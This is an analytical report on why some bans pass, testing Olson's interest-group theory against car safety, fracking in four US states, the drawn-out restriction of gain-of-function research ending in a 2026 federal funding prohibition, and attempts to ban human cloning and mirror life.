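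The sample also leaves out issues on which nobody hired a lobbyist, and Olson's theory is about which interests manage to hire one at all. So the study is good evidence against the idea that the richer side usually wins an open contest, but not against Olson's claim that many interests never enter one.

The results should discourage supporters of a ban for a different reason. Supporters are asking for change, while defenders of the activity can win if nothing happens. Proposals often die because Congress has too little time or attention, or because nobody can agree on the wording. Many such proposals would have failed without organised opposition, though the defenders will probably take the credit and the supporters will probably blame them.

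### How a scattered public wins

Diffuse interests win often enough that the United States has many laws on car safety and clean air. Wilson credited such laws to policy entrepreneurs, whose fairly regular method he described in *The Politics of Regulation*. The entrepreneur uses a scandal or crisis to rouse people who had not been paying attention, puts the industry on the defensive, and ties the bill to something almost everyone values, such as health. Contemporary Thinkers says that this kind of politics proved unexpectedly powerful between 1966 and 1994, and calls Wilson's scheme a useful corrective to the cynical assumption that special interests always prevail.

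Ralph Nader's campaign is an example of this method. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused car makers of selling vehicles they knew to be dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and when the press found out, a Senate subcommittee summoned the company's president, who apologised publicly in March 1966. A technical argument about steering columns had become a story about a giant company spying on its critic. Although the industry had been one of the strongest lobbies in the country, the safety bill passed that summer by 76 votes to 0 in the Senate and 371 to 0 in the House.

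Pollution law followed a similar course in 1970, though rivalry between politicians played a larger part. Senator Edmund Muskie was the leading sponsor of clean air legislation and a likely candidate for president. President Nixon had proposed a strong bill, and a group working with Nader published a report accusing Muskie of being soft on industry. Muskie responded with a much tougher bill, which required car makers to cut their main emissions by 90 per cent within about five years. The Senate passed it by 73 to 0. Because Muskie and Nixon each expected voters to reward whoever did more, the public did not need to form an organisation to get this result.

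Entrepreneurs also need people to work for them, and Olson's theory doesn't easily explain why anyone would. According to Contemporary Thinkers, Wilson began developing an answer with Peter Clark in 1961. He argued that people join groups for material rewards, but also for company and status (solidary incentives) and for the satisfaction of serving a cause (purposive incentives). This fits the young lawyers who worked for Nader for very little pay.

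Gunnar Trumbull goes further in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), arguing that diffuse interests are often strong because they are diffuse. A policy that helps everybody a little is easy to present as serving the public, while a small industry asking for help looks selfish and has to find a respectable ally. Trumbull calls the resulting partnerships "legitimacy coalitions". They may link an industry, a regulator or a social movement to the interests of a broad public. In consumer credit, one of his cases, American lenders won support from reformers who saw borrowing as a way for poorer households to get ahead. French lenders found few such allies and faced tighter limits.

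Trumbull's argument that the side with the more legitimate claim to speak for a scattered public tends to win is a good corrective to Olson, but it offers little way to tell in advance which side that will be. Both sides of a dispute can usually make such a claim. The opponents of a risky experiment speak for its possible victims, and its defenders speak for future patients.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) makes a more testable claim, that business loses power as an issue becomes more prominent. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter a great deal to company managers but interest few other people. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and left much of the drafting to committees on which business was well represented. The same managers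 had much less success on executive pay, which angers voters. Culpepper's explanation is that politicians who can win or lose votes over an issue have a reason to learn about it and to defy the experts.

His finding also explains the unanimous votes of 1966 and 1970 better than a simple count of lobbyists could. But an issue's prominence depends partly on the fight between the two sides, which complicates the finding. An industry that expects to lose in public will try to keep the issue in a committee, and if it succeeds, the issue will look as though it had always been obscure.

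### Fracking in four states

Car safety and takeover law are very different issues, whereas hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, lets us compare US states on the same technology. Drillers pump water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. The objections, chiefly polluted water and air, were similar across the states, but the size of the industry varied enormously.

| | What was proposed | Who decided | Local industry at the time | Result |
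|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vermont** | Ban | Legislature and Democratic governor | None, and no known gas worth extracting | Banned in 2012 |
| **New York** | Ban on high-volume fracking | Agencies under a Democratic governor | Some conventional wells, but a moratorium on high-volume fracking since 2008 | Announced in 2014, final in 2015 |
| **Maryland** | Ban | Democratic legislature and Republican governor | No fracking, though there was shale gas in the west | Banned in 2017 |
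| **Colorado** | Proposition 112: no new wells within 2,500 feet of homes, schools and water sources | Voters | Tens of thousands of active wells | Failed in 2018, about 55 to 45 per cent |

Proposition 112 was formally a setback rule, which set how far wells must be from other things. But the state's oil and gas regulator calculated that it would close about 85 per cent of non-federal land to new drilling, so the industry treated it as close to a ban. The main opposition committee, funded largely by oil and gas companies, raised roughly $40 million, while the supporters had between $1 million and $2 million. No comparable figure exists for the other three states, where the question did not go to the voters.

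The pattern fits Olson's theory. The three states that banned fracking had almost no fracking workers, while Colorado, which had a large industry, rejected a weaker measure, Proposition 112. Party explains only part of these outcomes. A Republican governor signed Maryland's ban, and Colorado's Democratic governor and the Democrat elected to succeed him both opposed Proposition 112.

Geology is a more serious rival explanation. Vermont gave up nothing by passing its ban, which is evidence of little except that symbolic bans are easy. New York is more informative because it sits on part of the Marcellus Shale, one of the largest gas fields in the world. Some landowners there had already signed leases and wanted the drilling to go ahead. In neighbouring Pennsylvania, which sits on the same shale, companies began drilling before much opposition had formed, and the state never banned it. Timing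 may explain the difference as much as the number of opponents does. New York's moratorium stopped the industry before it had workers, suppliers and towns that depended on it, so by 2014 there were fewer people to object to a ban. Low gas prices that year further reduced what the state stood to lose.

The states also made their decisions in different ways. New York's governor could act through his own agencies and avoid most of the veto points. Colorado's campaigners had to persuade more than a million voters, many of whom were worried about jobs and tax revenue. Some of those voters would probably have voted no even without the advertising. With only four states that differ this much, nobody can say how much of the Colorado result was due to the $40 million.

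The same ballot provides some evidence, however. Oil and gas money also supported Amendment 74, which would have required governments to compensate owners when a regulation lowered the value of their property. It failed with about 46 per cent of the vote, well short of the 55 per cent it needed. The industry had therefore stopped one change but failed to win another, with the same electorate and many of the same donors. Baumgartner and colleagues would have predicted this, since money seems to work much better in defending existing policy than in changing it.

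The industry's victory was also less complete than it looked. Democrats won control of the Colorado legislature in the same election, and in 2019 they passed a law requiring the state regulator to put health and safety first and giving local governments more power over drilling. In 2020 the regulator adopted a setback of 2,000 feet from homes and schools, though companies could still drill closer in certain cases, such as when the residents agreed.

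### Delay, narrowing and exemptions

When organised opponents cannot defeat a policy outright, they typically get it weakened or delayed. In Colorado's second attempt, they won two more years, a shorter distance and a list of exceptions. Nader wanted criminal penalties for car makers who knowingly broke the safety rules, but Congress left them out of the 1966 law. In 1970 the Senate unanimously approved emission cuts due by 1975. After car makers said they could not comply, the government and Congress postponed the cuts several times, and the full standards for two of the main pollutants did not apply until the 1980 and 1981 models.

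Exemptions are the easiest of these to win because hardly anyone notices them. In 2005, before most Americans had heard of fracking, Congress passed a long energy bill that exempted it from federal rules on injecting fluids underground, unless the drillers used diesel fuel. Few voters knew about the provision or who had asked for it. Nine years later, after crowds had protested against fracking at the governor's public appearances, New York banned it, even though the gas industry was far larger nationally than it had been in 2005.

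Olson's theory therefore predicts fairly well what happens in the stages of policymaking that the public does not watch: the committee draft, the definitions, the deadlines and the years of enforcement that follow. It predicts the final vote on a prominent issue poorly, because politicians then have their own reasons to side with a large public, and even the richest lobby may have no allies. The theory predicts these votes better when the industry employs many local people, because the industry's defenders then include voters as well as companies.

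It is uncertain how far this carries over to bans. Car makers had a reason to accept defeat and bargain over the details, because they went on selling cars after 1966 and could pass much of the cost on to their customers, but a company facing a ban on its only product has no such reason. None of the large samples separates bans from other proposals. In the fracking cases, hardly anyone would have had to stop work in any of the three states that adopted a ban.

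## Why was gain-of-function research restricted so late, and how far does the 2026 prohibition reach?

A ban on gain-of-function research would stop people who were already doing it, whereas the fracking bans in Vermont, New York and Maryland stopped almost nobody's work. But few people have ever done gain-of-function research. In 2024 the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, one of its best-known critics, endorsed a Senate bill to control it and estimated that the bill's definitions covered less than 0.1 per cent of biomedical research (Biosafety Now, *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!*). Even so, almost fifteen years passed between the first major dispute over the experiments and a general prohibition on federal funding for them.

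### From bird flu to the 2024 policy

The dispute began in late 2011, when news spread that Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had each modified bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. The natural virus rarely infected people, but about half of those known to have caught it had died. Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had helped pay for both projects.

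An expert panel that advises the government on biosecurity first recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012 with some revisions. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* names two influential supporters of publication: Francis Collins, then director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the experiments. In December 2011, they and a colleague had defended the work in a Washington Post article, "A flu risk worth taking". In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson argues that virologists did not dare to disagree publicly after that. He is a committed opponent of the research and gives no figures for how many kept quiet, but the incentive he describes is plausible, because virologists who criticised the work would also be criticising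 the people who funded their field.

In the summer of 2014, government laboratories had a series of accidents. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were exposed to anthrax, the agency shipped a sample contaminated with bird flu, and somebody found old vials of smallpox in an NIH refrigerator. These incidents showed that well-run laboratories make mistakes, although none involved gain-of-function research. That autumn the Obama administration paused funding for such research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

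The pause had gaps. It did not stop EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, from studying bat coronaviruses with NIH money, some of which went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Ralph Baric, a University of North Carolina virologist who worked on the project, later suggested that its experiments had not met the definition of gain of function.

The pause ended in 2017, during the first Trump administration, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a new framework. NIH would decide whether a proposed project might create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it would refer the project to a departmental committee, which could recommend changes or rejection. NIH would make the final decision. The committee seems never to have rejected a project. It let two projects resume and approved a third with changes, though NIH then moved that project's money to other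 methods. NIH never referred the EcoHealth project to the committee.

This arrangement gave the defenders a great advantage, because the committee could not stop projects it never reviewed. NIH was judging the danger of experiments it had chosen to fund, and its leaders had publicly defended their value.

The government asked its biosecurity panel to review the rules in January 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, and the panel did not report until March 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used the panel's recommendations in a policy issued in May 2024, which was due to take effect a year later. The policy merged several overlapping sets of rules and clarified which experiments needed extra scrutiny. But funding agencies would still have decided which projects qualified for the stricter review, as Britschgi (2025) points out in *The Trump Administration Misses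 Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. Leaving that decision to the agencies was the weakest part of the 2017 framework.

### The defenders and their case

Virologists defended the research mainly through journals and scientific societies. In 2023 more than 100 of them signed a commentary in the *Journal of Virology* listing useful gain-of-function experiments and warning that bills in Congress would feed an "anti-science, fear-based movement". Many of them published another in 2024, arguing that proposals for more oversight were already discouraging research. One signatory, Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had stopped work for up to six months while waiting for reviews, which is a long time for a doctoral student.

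The American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional body, had the staff and members to make these arguments in Washington. Universities had lobbyists too. At a Senate hearing in 2024, the chief witness against stricter rules was Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official who had joined Lewis-Burke Associates, a firm that lobbies for universities and scientific societies. According to The American Conservative's *Rand Paul*, she testified that the United States already had the world's most rigorous oversight of pathogen research, and that making such work too hard would leave the country less prepared for the next threat.

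Defenders of gain-of-function research argue mainly that it helps us prepare for outbreaks. If scientists know which genetic changes help a virus spread among people, health agencies can look for those changes in the wild and start work on vaccines earlier. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, says this already happens with bird flu, where new strains with worrying changes get priority for vaccine development.

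Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replies that a virus evolving in nature may change differently from one in a laboratory. He also says the bird flu experiments produced no new information that anyone could have used to develop countermeasures for people. Sutton answers that the exact change matters less than its effect on the virus. This reasonably answers Lipsitch's first point, but it does not show that agencies needed such dangerous experiments to learn what to look for. Other critics argue that researchers could learn much of the same from weakened viruses or parts of viruses.

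Nobody has reliable numbers for the risk. If a year of this research has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, it is ten. When Lipsitch presented such estimates at a workshop in 2015, Fouchier said that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. Some defenders had argued in 2014 that the scientific understanding gained from the experiments should count as a benefit, even though it is almost impossible to measure. With both the risk and the benefit so uncertain, whether the research is restricted depends heavily on which side has to prove its case, and until 2025 that was usually the critics.

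A more moderate position is that most gain-of-function research is not the problem. An article in Think Global Health reviewed about 7,000 publications on experiments that added or removed functions, and found that most of the gain-of-function work did not use the highest-risk pathogens. It called for rules aimed at the dangerous minority of experiments, with definitions clear enough for scientists to know whether their own work was covered. A narrow rule should also be easier to pass, since it gives fewer scientists a reason to object.

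### Bills in two states and in Congress

Some state legislators pursued their own bans without waiting for the federal government. In 2023, Florida banned research likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and Governor Ron DeSantis signed the ban along with other bills prompted by COVID-19. Wisconsin legislators proposed a similar ban the same year. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Kawaoka has his laboratory, opposed it, and it did not become law.

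Olson's theory would predict this contrast, since Florida had no laboratory so closely identified with this research. But Florida also had a Republican governor known for opposing federal COVID-19 policy, while Wisconsin had a Democratic governor who could have vetoed a ban. Comparing the two states therefore cannot separate the university's influence from the effect of the governor's party.

The most important proposal in Congress was the Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced in 2024. According to EIN Presswire's *S. 4667, Risky Research Review Act*, it would have created an independent board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to decide whether federal agencies could fund high-risk projects. The board could also have suspended funding for existing projects. The bill would have taken these decisions away from NIH, but it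 would not have banned the research.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which then had a Democratic chairman, approved the bill by 8 votes to 1, but it went no further before that Congress ended. Paul introduced it again in 2025, and it has still not become law. The committee vote makes it hard to blame the bill's failure on one party alone. The failure is also weak evidence that the virologists' lobbying worked, because most bills fail.

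### Executive Order 14292 and a year of delay

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research more broadly, ended federal funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China, and told agencies to suspend work elsewhere until OSTP wrote a permanent policy, which was due by September 2. Some critics of the research were disappointed because an earlier draft of the order had reportedly banned federal funding for it outright.

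NIH stopped considering new grants for such work two days later. In June it announced that it would suspend existing projects too, and it gave grant holders until June 30 to report any it had missed, according to a notice from the University of Maine. In July it suspended 40 projects. To the critics' surprise, most involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses.

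Ebright accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by failing to report the dangerous projects they managed. He said that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list. If he is right, the research's defenders achieved more inside NIH than they could have in public. But at least part of the gap may come from a difference in definitions. Several months earlier, an NIH spokesperson had told Undark that the agency was funding no studies likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, using an older, narrower definition. Officials accustomed to that definition may have sincerely counted far fewer projects than Ebright did, though this would not explain why the list included the harmless bacteria.

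The September 2 deadline passed without a policy. In August the government had dismissed two advisers who wanted strict rules, Edward Hammond and the geneticist Bryce Nickels. Nickels told Britschgi that the arguments inside NIH had been about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. He saw no practical reason for the delay. But OSTP was also writing the administration's AI policy, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was busy with disputes over vaccines, so inattention may explain part of it. Ebright feared that the final policy would cover only research in China and similar countries.

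### What the 2026 policy prohibits

His fear proved wrong. OSTP approved the policy on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The administration released it on July 28, almost eleven months late. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

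The text, U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal money for research that meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
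4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; or
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, to the first of these.

The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or the loss of trade in an important crop. This condition matters a lot because the list of outcomes is so broad. Earlier rules mostly relied on lists of pathogens, but the 2026 policy covers any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing. A scientist who makes a common laboratory bacterium resistant to a drug achieves one of the seven outcomes, so the work is allowed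 only if it could not have such consequences.

The policy also has a category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after a review. It covers work that relevant experts would expect to have a non-trivial chance of producing one of the outcomes. Work falls outside the category if they would call the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, and it is prohibited if the risk is "substantial". The policy gives no number for any of these boundaries, so if three experts put the chance of increased transmissibility at 2, 10 and 25 per cent, each could defend a different answer about whether the experiment needs a review or is prohibited.

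ASM objected to this ambiguity in a statement quoted by Wain-Hobson, complaining that the definitions are broad and the penalties high, and that the result will be a ban on "swaths of research". Wain-Hobson rejects this because an expert report identified similar categories of concern in 2004. But ASM's complaint about the wording is stronger than he allows, because a category that can lose a university its funding has to be much more precise than one that only calls for discussion. CIDRAP also quotes an ASM official, Allen Segal, who would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit the work.

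The lead scientist and a committee at the scientist's institution first assess the risks and benefits of potential research. If an agency wants to fund it, they must then write a plan to keep it from becoming the prohibited kind. A single national body reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, usually within 90 days, and the agency decides.

This partly corrects the weakness in the 2017 framework. Agencies must pass scientists' declarations about such research to the review body, which can also audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. The body must name its members and publish an annual report. However, the funding agencies set it up, and its recommendations do not formally bind them. Paul's bill would have given a board outside those agencies the power to refuse.

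Purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, remains legal to fund unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes making the designed agent in a laboratory. Wain-Hobson describes this as a prohibition on AI-assisted design when someone turns the design into a living microbe, which is accurate for federally funded work that meets the policy's other conditions. A design could still be dangerous before anyone makes the agent, because people without federal grants might use it. OSTP must also convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

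The policy does not target vaccines and other medical countermeasures. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh a project's contribution to such countermeasures against its dangers. In a declared emergency, or when research is critical to national security, department heads can ask for a faster review if the potential benefits exceed the risks. The policy has no express waiver of the prohibition, though a generous reading of the faster-review provision might come close to one.

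A violation may lead to the immediate loss of current grants and up to five years without federal life-science funding. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, so the penalties can reach a whole institution. Scientists who find that their work may have become prohibited must stop and report it within 24 hours. Future grants and contracts must make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that knowingly gave a false assurance of compliance could then owe three times the government's losses.

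### What remains legal

The policy's main limit is that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research and all funding of it by American entities (footnote 1). The president can attach conditions to federal money, but a general ban on privately funded experiments needs a law. An interagency group is to explore what further rules or legislation might cover such experiments.

A company with no federal money can therefore continue these experiments, subject to existing laws on dangerous pathogens. The policy only encourages it to adopt similar safeguards, and warns that failing to do so might affect its eligibility for federal funding later. A university that takes federal life-science money must identify any privately funded experiments of this kind and report them every year. The policy does not order the university to stop them, though its lawyers may well advise it to.

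The policy also does not bind foreign governments or laboratories that use their own money. According to Undark, a 2023 review found that researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of published gain-of-function studies, most of which were not the dangerous kind. Baric worries that restrictions will move virology to countries with looser rules. If much of it moved, the United States would lose the research but still face much of the risk, since a pandemic that started abroad would still reach it. The policy does cut off American money for such work overseas, including in countries that might otherwise have hosted it.

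### When the rules take effect

The policy takes effect in stages, not on a single date. CIDRAP and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) both give mid-November 2026 as the time when the policy takes effect. Section 4 actually sets several deadlines, counted from the policy's issuance. If that means July 20, they are:

| Days | Date | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
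| **90** | October 18, 2026 | Funding agencies set up the national review body |
| **120** | November 17, 2026 | Agencies give institutions guidance, and officials draw up a list of foreign entities of concern |
| **180** | January 16, 2027 | Institutions set up review committees, appoint a responsible contact and establish training, and agencies add the new terms to grants and contracts |

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts the deadlines from the policy's release on July 28, which would make each one eight days later. The policy's first section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but section 4 seems to require it within 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days, so the guidance is due in mid-November. Much of the enforcement system is not due until January.

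As of early October 2026, NIH does not appear to have published its guidance or announced that the review body exists. Until both are in place, the suspensions under the executive order continue for projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous research. NIH can then send those projects for review and restart the ones that pass. Delay usually helps the defenders of an activity, but here it keeps their experiments stopped, so virologists with flagged projects have a good reason to want the new system running quickly.

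They can also still influence the details. NIH is separately rewriting its general laboratory safety rules and is accepting comments until October 19 (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft rules would extend oversight to all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Congress has not passed the law called for in footnote 1.

### Why the change came in 2025 and 2026

The interest-group account explains the years before 2020 well. A few virologists cared intensely about the rules, while most people had never heard of gain-of-function research. Experts and officials argued in technical language and with little public attention, the conditions in which Culpepper found that organised interests do best. The virologists didn't need a large lobbying budget, because the agency that oversaw them largely agreed with them. Their critics had to argue against the leaders of NIH.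 Wain-Hobson points out that the scientists who warned against mirror life met no such opposition from powerful officials.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the hazard vivid. Even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two prominent defenders of the research, conceded in August 2020 that their critics had been right about how vulnerable the world was. But the pandemic alone led only to the moderate policy of 2024, so something else must explain why a prohibition followed so soon afterwards.

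The president's party alone does not explain the timing, since a Democratic administration imposed the 2014 pause and Trump's first administration ended it. By his second term, however, COVID-19 had turned the research into a partisan grievance. The day after the 2026 policy came out, Fauci appeared before the Senate committee that Paul now chaired and repeatedly refused to answer questions, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). A week later the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026).

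That anger helped the ban within the executive branch, where Republicans did not need Democratic votes, but it may have hurt the chances of legislation. The same committee had approved Paul's bill by 8 to 1 two years earlier, when the question was how to supervise research. Democrats might still support the bill, since contempt is a separate question. However, a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a campaign that vilifies Fauci gives Democrats less reason to help.

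Wain-Hobson gives most of the credit to the new leaders of NIH. One of them, Bhattacharya, had served on the board of Biosafety Now and campaigned for Paul's bill. The policy entrepreneurs Wilson describes usually have to put pressure on an agency from outside, but Bhattacharya was appointed to run one. He owed the job to the election, though, so his appointment is hard to separate from the change of administration. Even with him in charge, the government took almost fifteen months after the executive order to finish the policy, so leading the agency did not give him control of everyone below him.

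The defenders' dependence on federal money probably explains why they did not resist more. The ban mainly affected virologists, whose employers had far more federal money at stake in other research. NIH ended more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, though judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. Suppose a university receives $500 million a year in life-science grants, of which $1 million pays for experiments the policy would ban. If fighting the policy raised its chance of losing the other $499 million by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about $5 million, five times what it was trying to protect.

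Olson's theory can accommodate this if we treat the university, rather than the virologist, as the interest group, but it does not explain the timing. Virologists depended on NIH just as heavily in 2012, when this helped them because NIH's leaders wanted the research to continue. In 2025, different people controlled the money. The pandemic, the partisan anger, the election and the new appointments came so close together that we cannot tell from this one case how much each contributed.

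The theory does predict that a small group with a lasting stake will keep trying to weaken the restrictions after the public has lost interest, and the policy gives it opportunities. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years. A later administration could narrow the definition of "substantial risk", or withdraw the whole policy, without Congress's approval.

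## What happened to other bans whose targets had few defenders?

The gain-of-function case alone cannot show how much it mattered that the research had few defenders. Four other activities also had few defenders when someone proposed banning them: cloning human beings, creating mirror-image organisms ("mirror life," which the 2026 policy also covers), cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space (solar geoengineering), and growing meat from animal cells.

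| | Who defended it | Who wanted a ban | Where the line fell | What passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human cloning** | Almost nobody for cloned babies, but patient groups, universities and biotechnology firms for research | Nearly everyone for cloned babies, but mainly abortion opponents for research | Disputed: all cloning, or only cloning to produce a child | No federal ban in the United States, various state laws, and a non-binding UN declaration |
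| **Mirror life** | Almost nobody | Researchers in the field | Living organisms, not individual mirror molecules | A US funding ban in 2026 |
| **Solar geoengineering** | A few researchers, and cloud seeders caught by the wording | Residents who feared secret spraying | Any release meant to change temperature, weather or sunlight | Bans in three states, out of 38 where legislators proposed them |
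| **Cultivated meat** | Small new companies, and some ranchers | Other ranchers, and several governors | Sale, and in some states production | Bans in seven states by mid-2025 |

### Human cloning and the two rival bans

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell and transferred the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. They transferred 277 such embryos and got one lamb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006). At that failure rate, trying the technique on people would have been extremely dangerous for the mothers and children. The open supporters of human cloning were a few fertility doctors, a Chicago scientist named Richard Seed, and the Raelians, a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth.

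A ban on cloning babies should therefore have been easy to pass, but scientists hoped to use the same first step for medicine. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they would make an embryo from a patient's cell, take stem cells from it after about five days, and try to grow replacement tissue to treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. Taking the stem cells destroys the embryo, so people who consider an embryo a human life wanted the ban to cover research cloning too.

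In 1998, the Senate considered a Republican bill to ban all cloning and a Democratic bill to ban only reproductive cloning, which produces a child. The Republican bill's supporters lost a vote to end debate by 42 to 54, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The biotechnology industry officially supported the narrow bill but made no effort to pass it after the broad one failed. The Center campaigned for limits on cloning, so it was not a neutral observer of the industry. Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the narrow bill, told the Senate there was no need to act right away because no reputable scientist wanted to clone a person.

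In July 2001, after two teams had announced plans to clone people, the House passed a total ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162. The Senate seemed likely to follow. But patient groups, universities and companies had formed the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, which had about 70 members by the following spring, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). It placed more than 30 opinion pieces in newspapers, and Michael J. Fox, Christopher Reeve and Muhammad Ali testified against the total ban. Its lobbyists stopped saying "cloning" and said "regenerative medicine" or "nuclear transplantation" instead. Tom Daschle, the Democrat who controlled the Senate's calendar, had been uncomfortable with research cloning in 2001 but was defending it a year later.

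By June 2002, 42 senators supported the total ban and nearly 60 supported a narrow one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover*. Almost every senator therefore wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, but the Senate never voted on either bill.

Each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Someone who believes that an embryo is a human life would rank a total ban on cloning first and a narrow ban last, since a narrow ban would let laboratories make cloned embryos as long as they didn't let the embryos develop. Patient groups would rank the narrow ban first and the total ban last. Hardly anyone's first choice was to leave the law alone, but neither side could get its preferred ban through both chambers.

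The defenders of research cloning had less reason to compromise. President Bush had promised to veto any bill that allowed it, so they could not expect a law they liked, but they could continue their work without one. The University of North Carolina's *Case Overview, Human Cloning*, from Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying, notes that they were more content with the status quo than their opponents. The Food and Drug Administration had also claimed authority over reproductive cloning in 2001. Some lawyers doubted the claim, but the biotechnology industry preferred it to a new law.

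Even a claim that human cloning had succeeded did not break the deadlock. On December 27, 2002, Clonaid, a company founded by the Raelians' leader, announced the birth of the first cloned baby, but it never produced any evidence. The same day, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research (2002) urged Congress to outlaw reproductive cloning quickly. Two months later, the House again passed a total ban, by 241 to 155, after rejecting a narrow one by 174 to 231. The Coalition said the vote had made any ban impossible that year.

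Democrats controlled the House by 2007 and brought up a narrow bill. It defined human cloning as putting a cloned embryo into a uterus and set penalties of up to ten years in prison, according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2007* (2007). Opponents said it would make it a crime to let a cloned embryo live. The bill needed two-thirds of the vote under a fast-track procedure but lost 204 to 213. Republicans voted against it 182 to 14, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*, though few if any of the 182 wanted cloned babies.

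The total ban failed in the Senate because it was so broad. Patient groups would have had no reason to fight a bill that only banned cloning babies. But the ban's breadth also attracted support. The National Right to Life Committee, the leading anti-abortion group, spent $418,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2001, according to National Journal (2001), and devoted up to a third of its policy budget that year to cloning and stem cells. It would not have done this for a narrow bill, and its allies in Congress voted one down in 2007. Narrowing a ban can therefore reduce support as well as opposition. Narrowing is most likely to help when supporters care mainly about the part that remains.

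A ban could pass where one camp clearly dominated. According to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015), seven states, including Oklahoma and North Dakota, clearly banned cloning for both reproduction and research. Ten others, including California and Massachusetts, banned it for reproduction but permitted it for research.

The United Nations reached the same deadlock as the United States. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning and left research cloning for later, because they expected no consensus on a full ban. Other governments insisted on a full ban. They always had more votes than the other side, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005), but never enough for a binding treaty. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

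### Scientists who asked for limits on mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much response. It would also have few natural predators.

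In December 2024, an international group of scientists described these dangers in the journal *Science* and in a longer technical report. They called for a moratorium and a public discussion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Some of them had tried to create mirror life before deciding against it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group believed nobody was still actively working on mirror bacteria.

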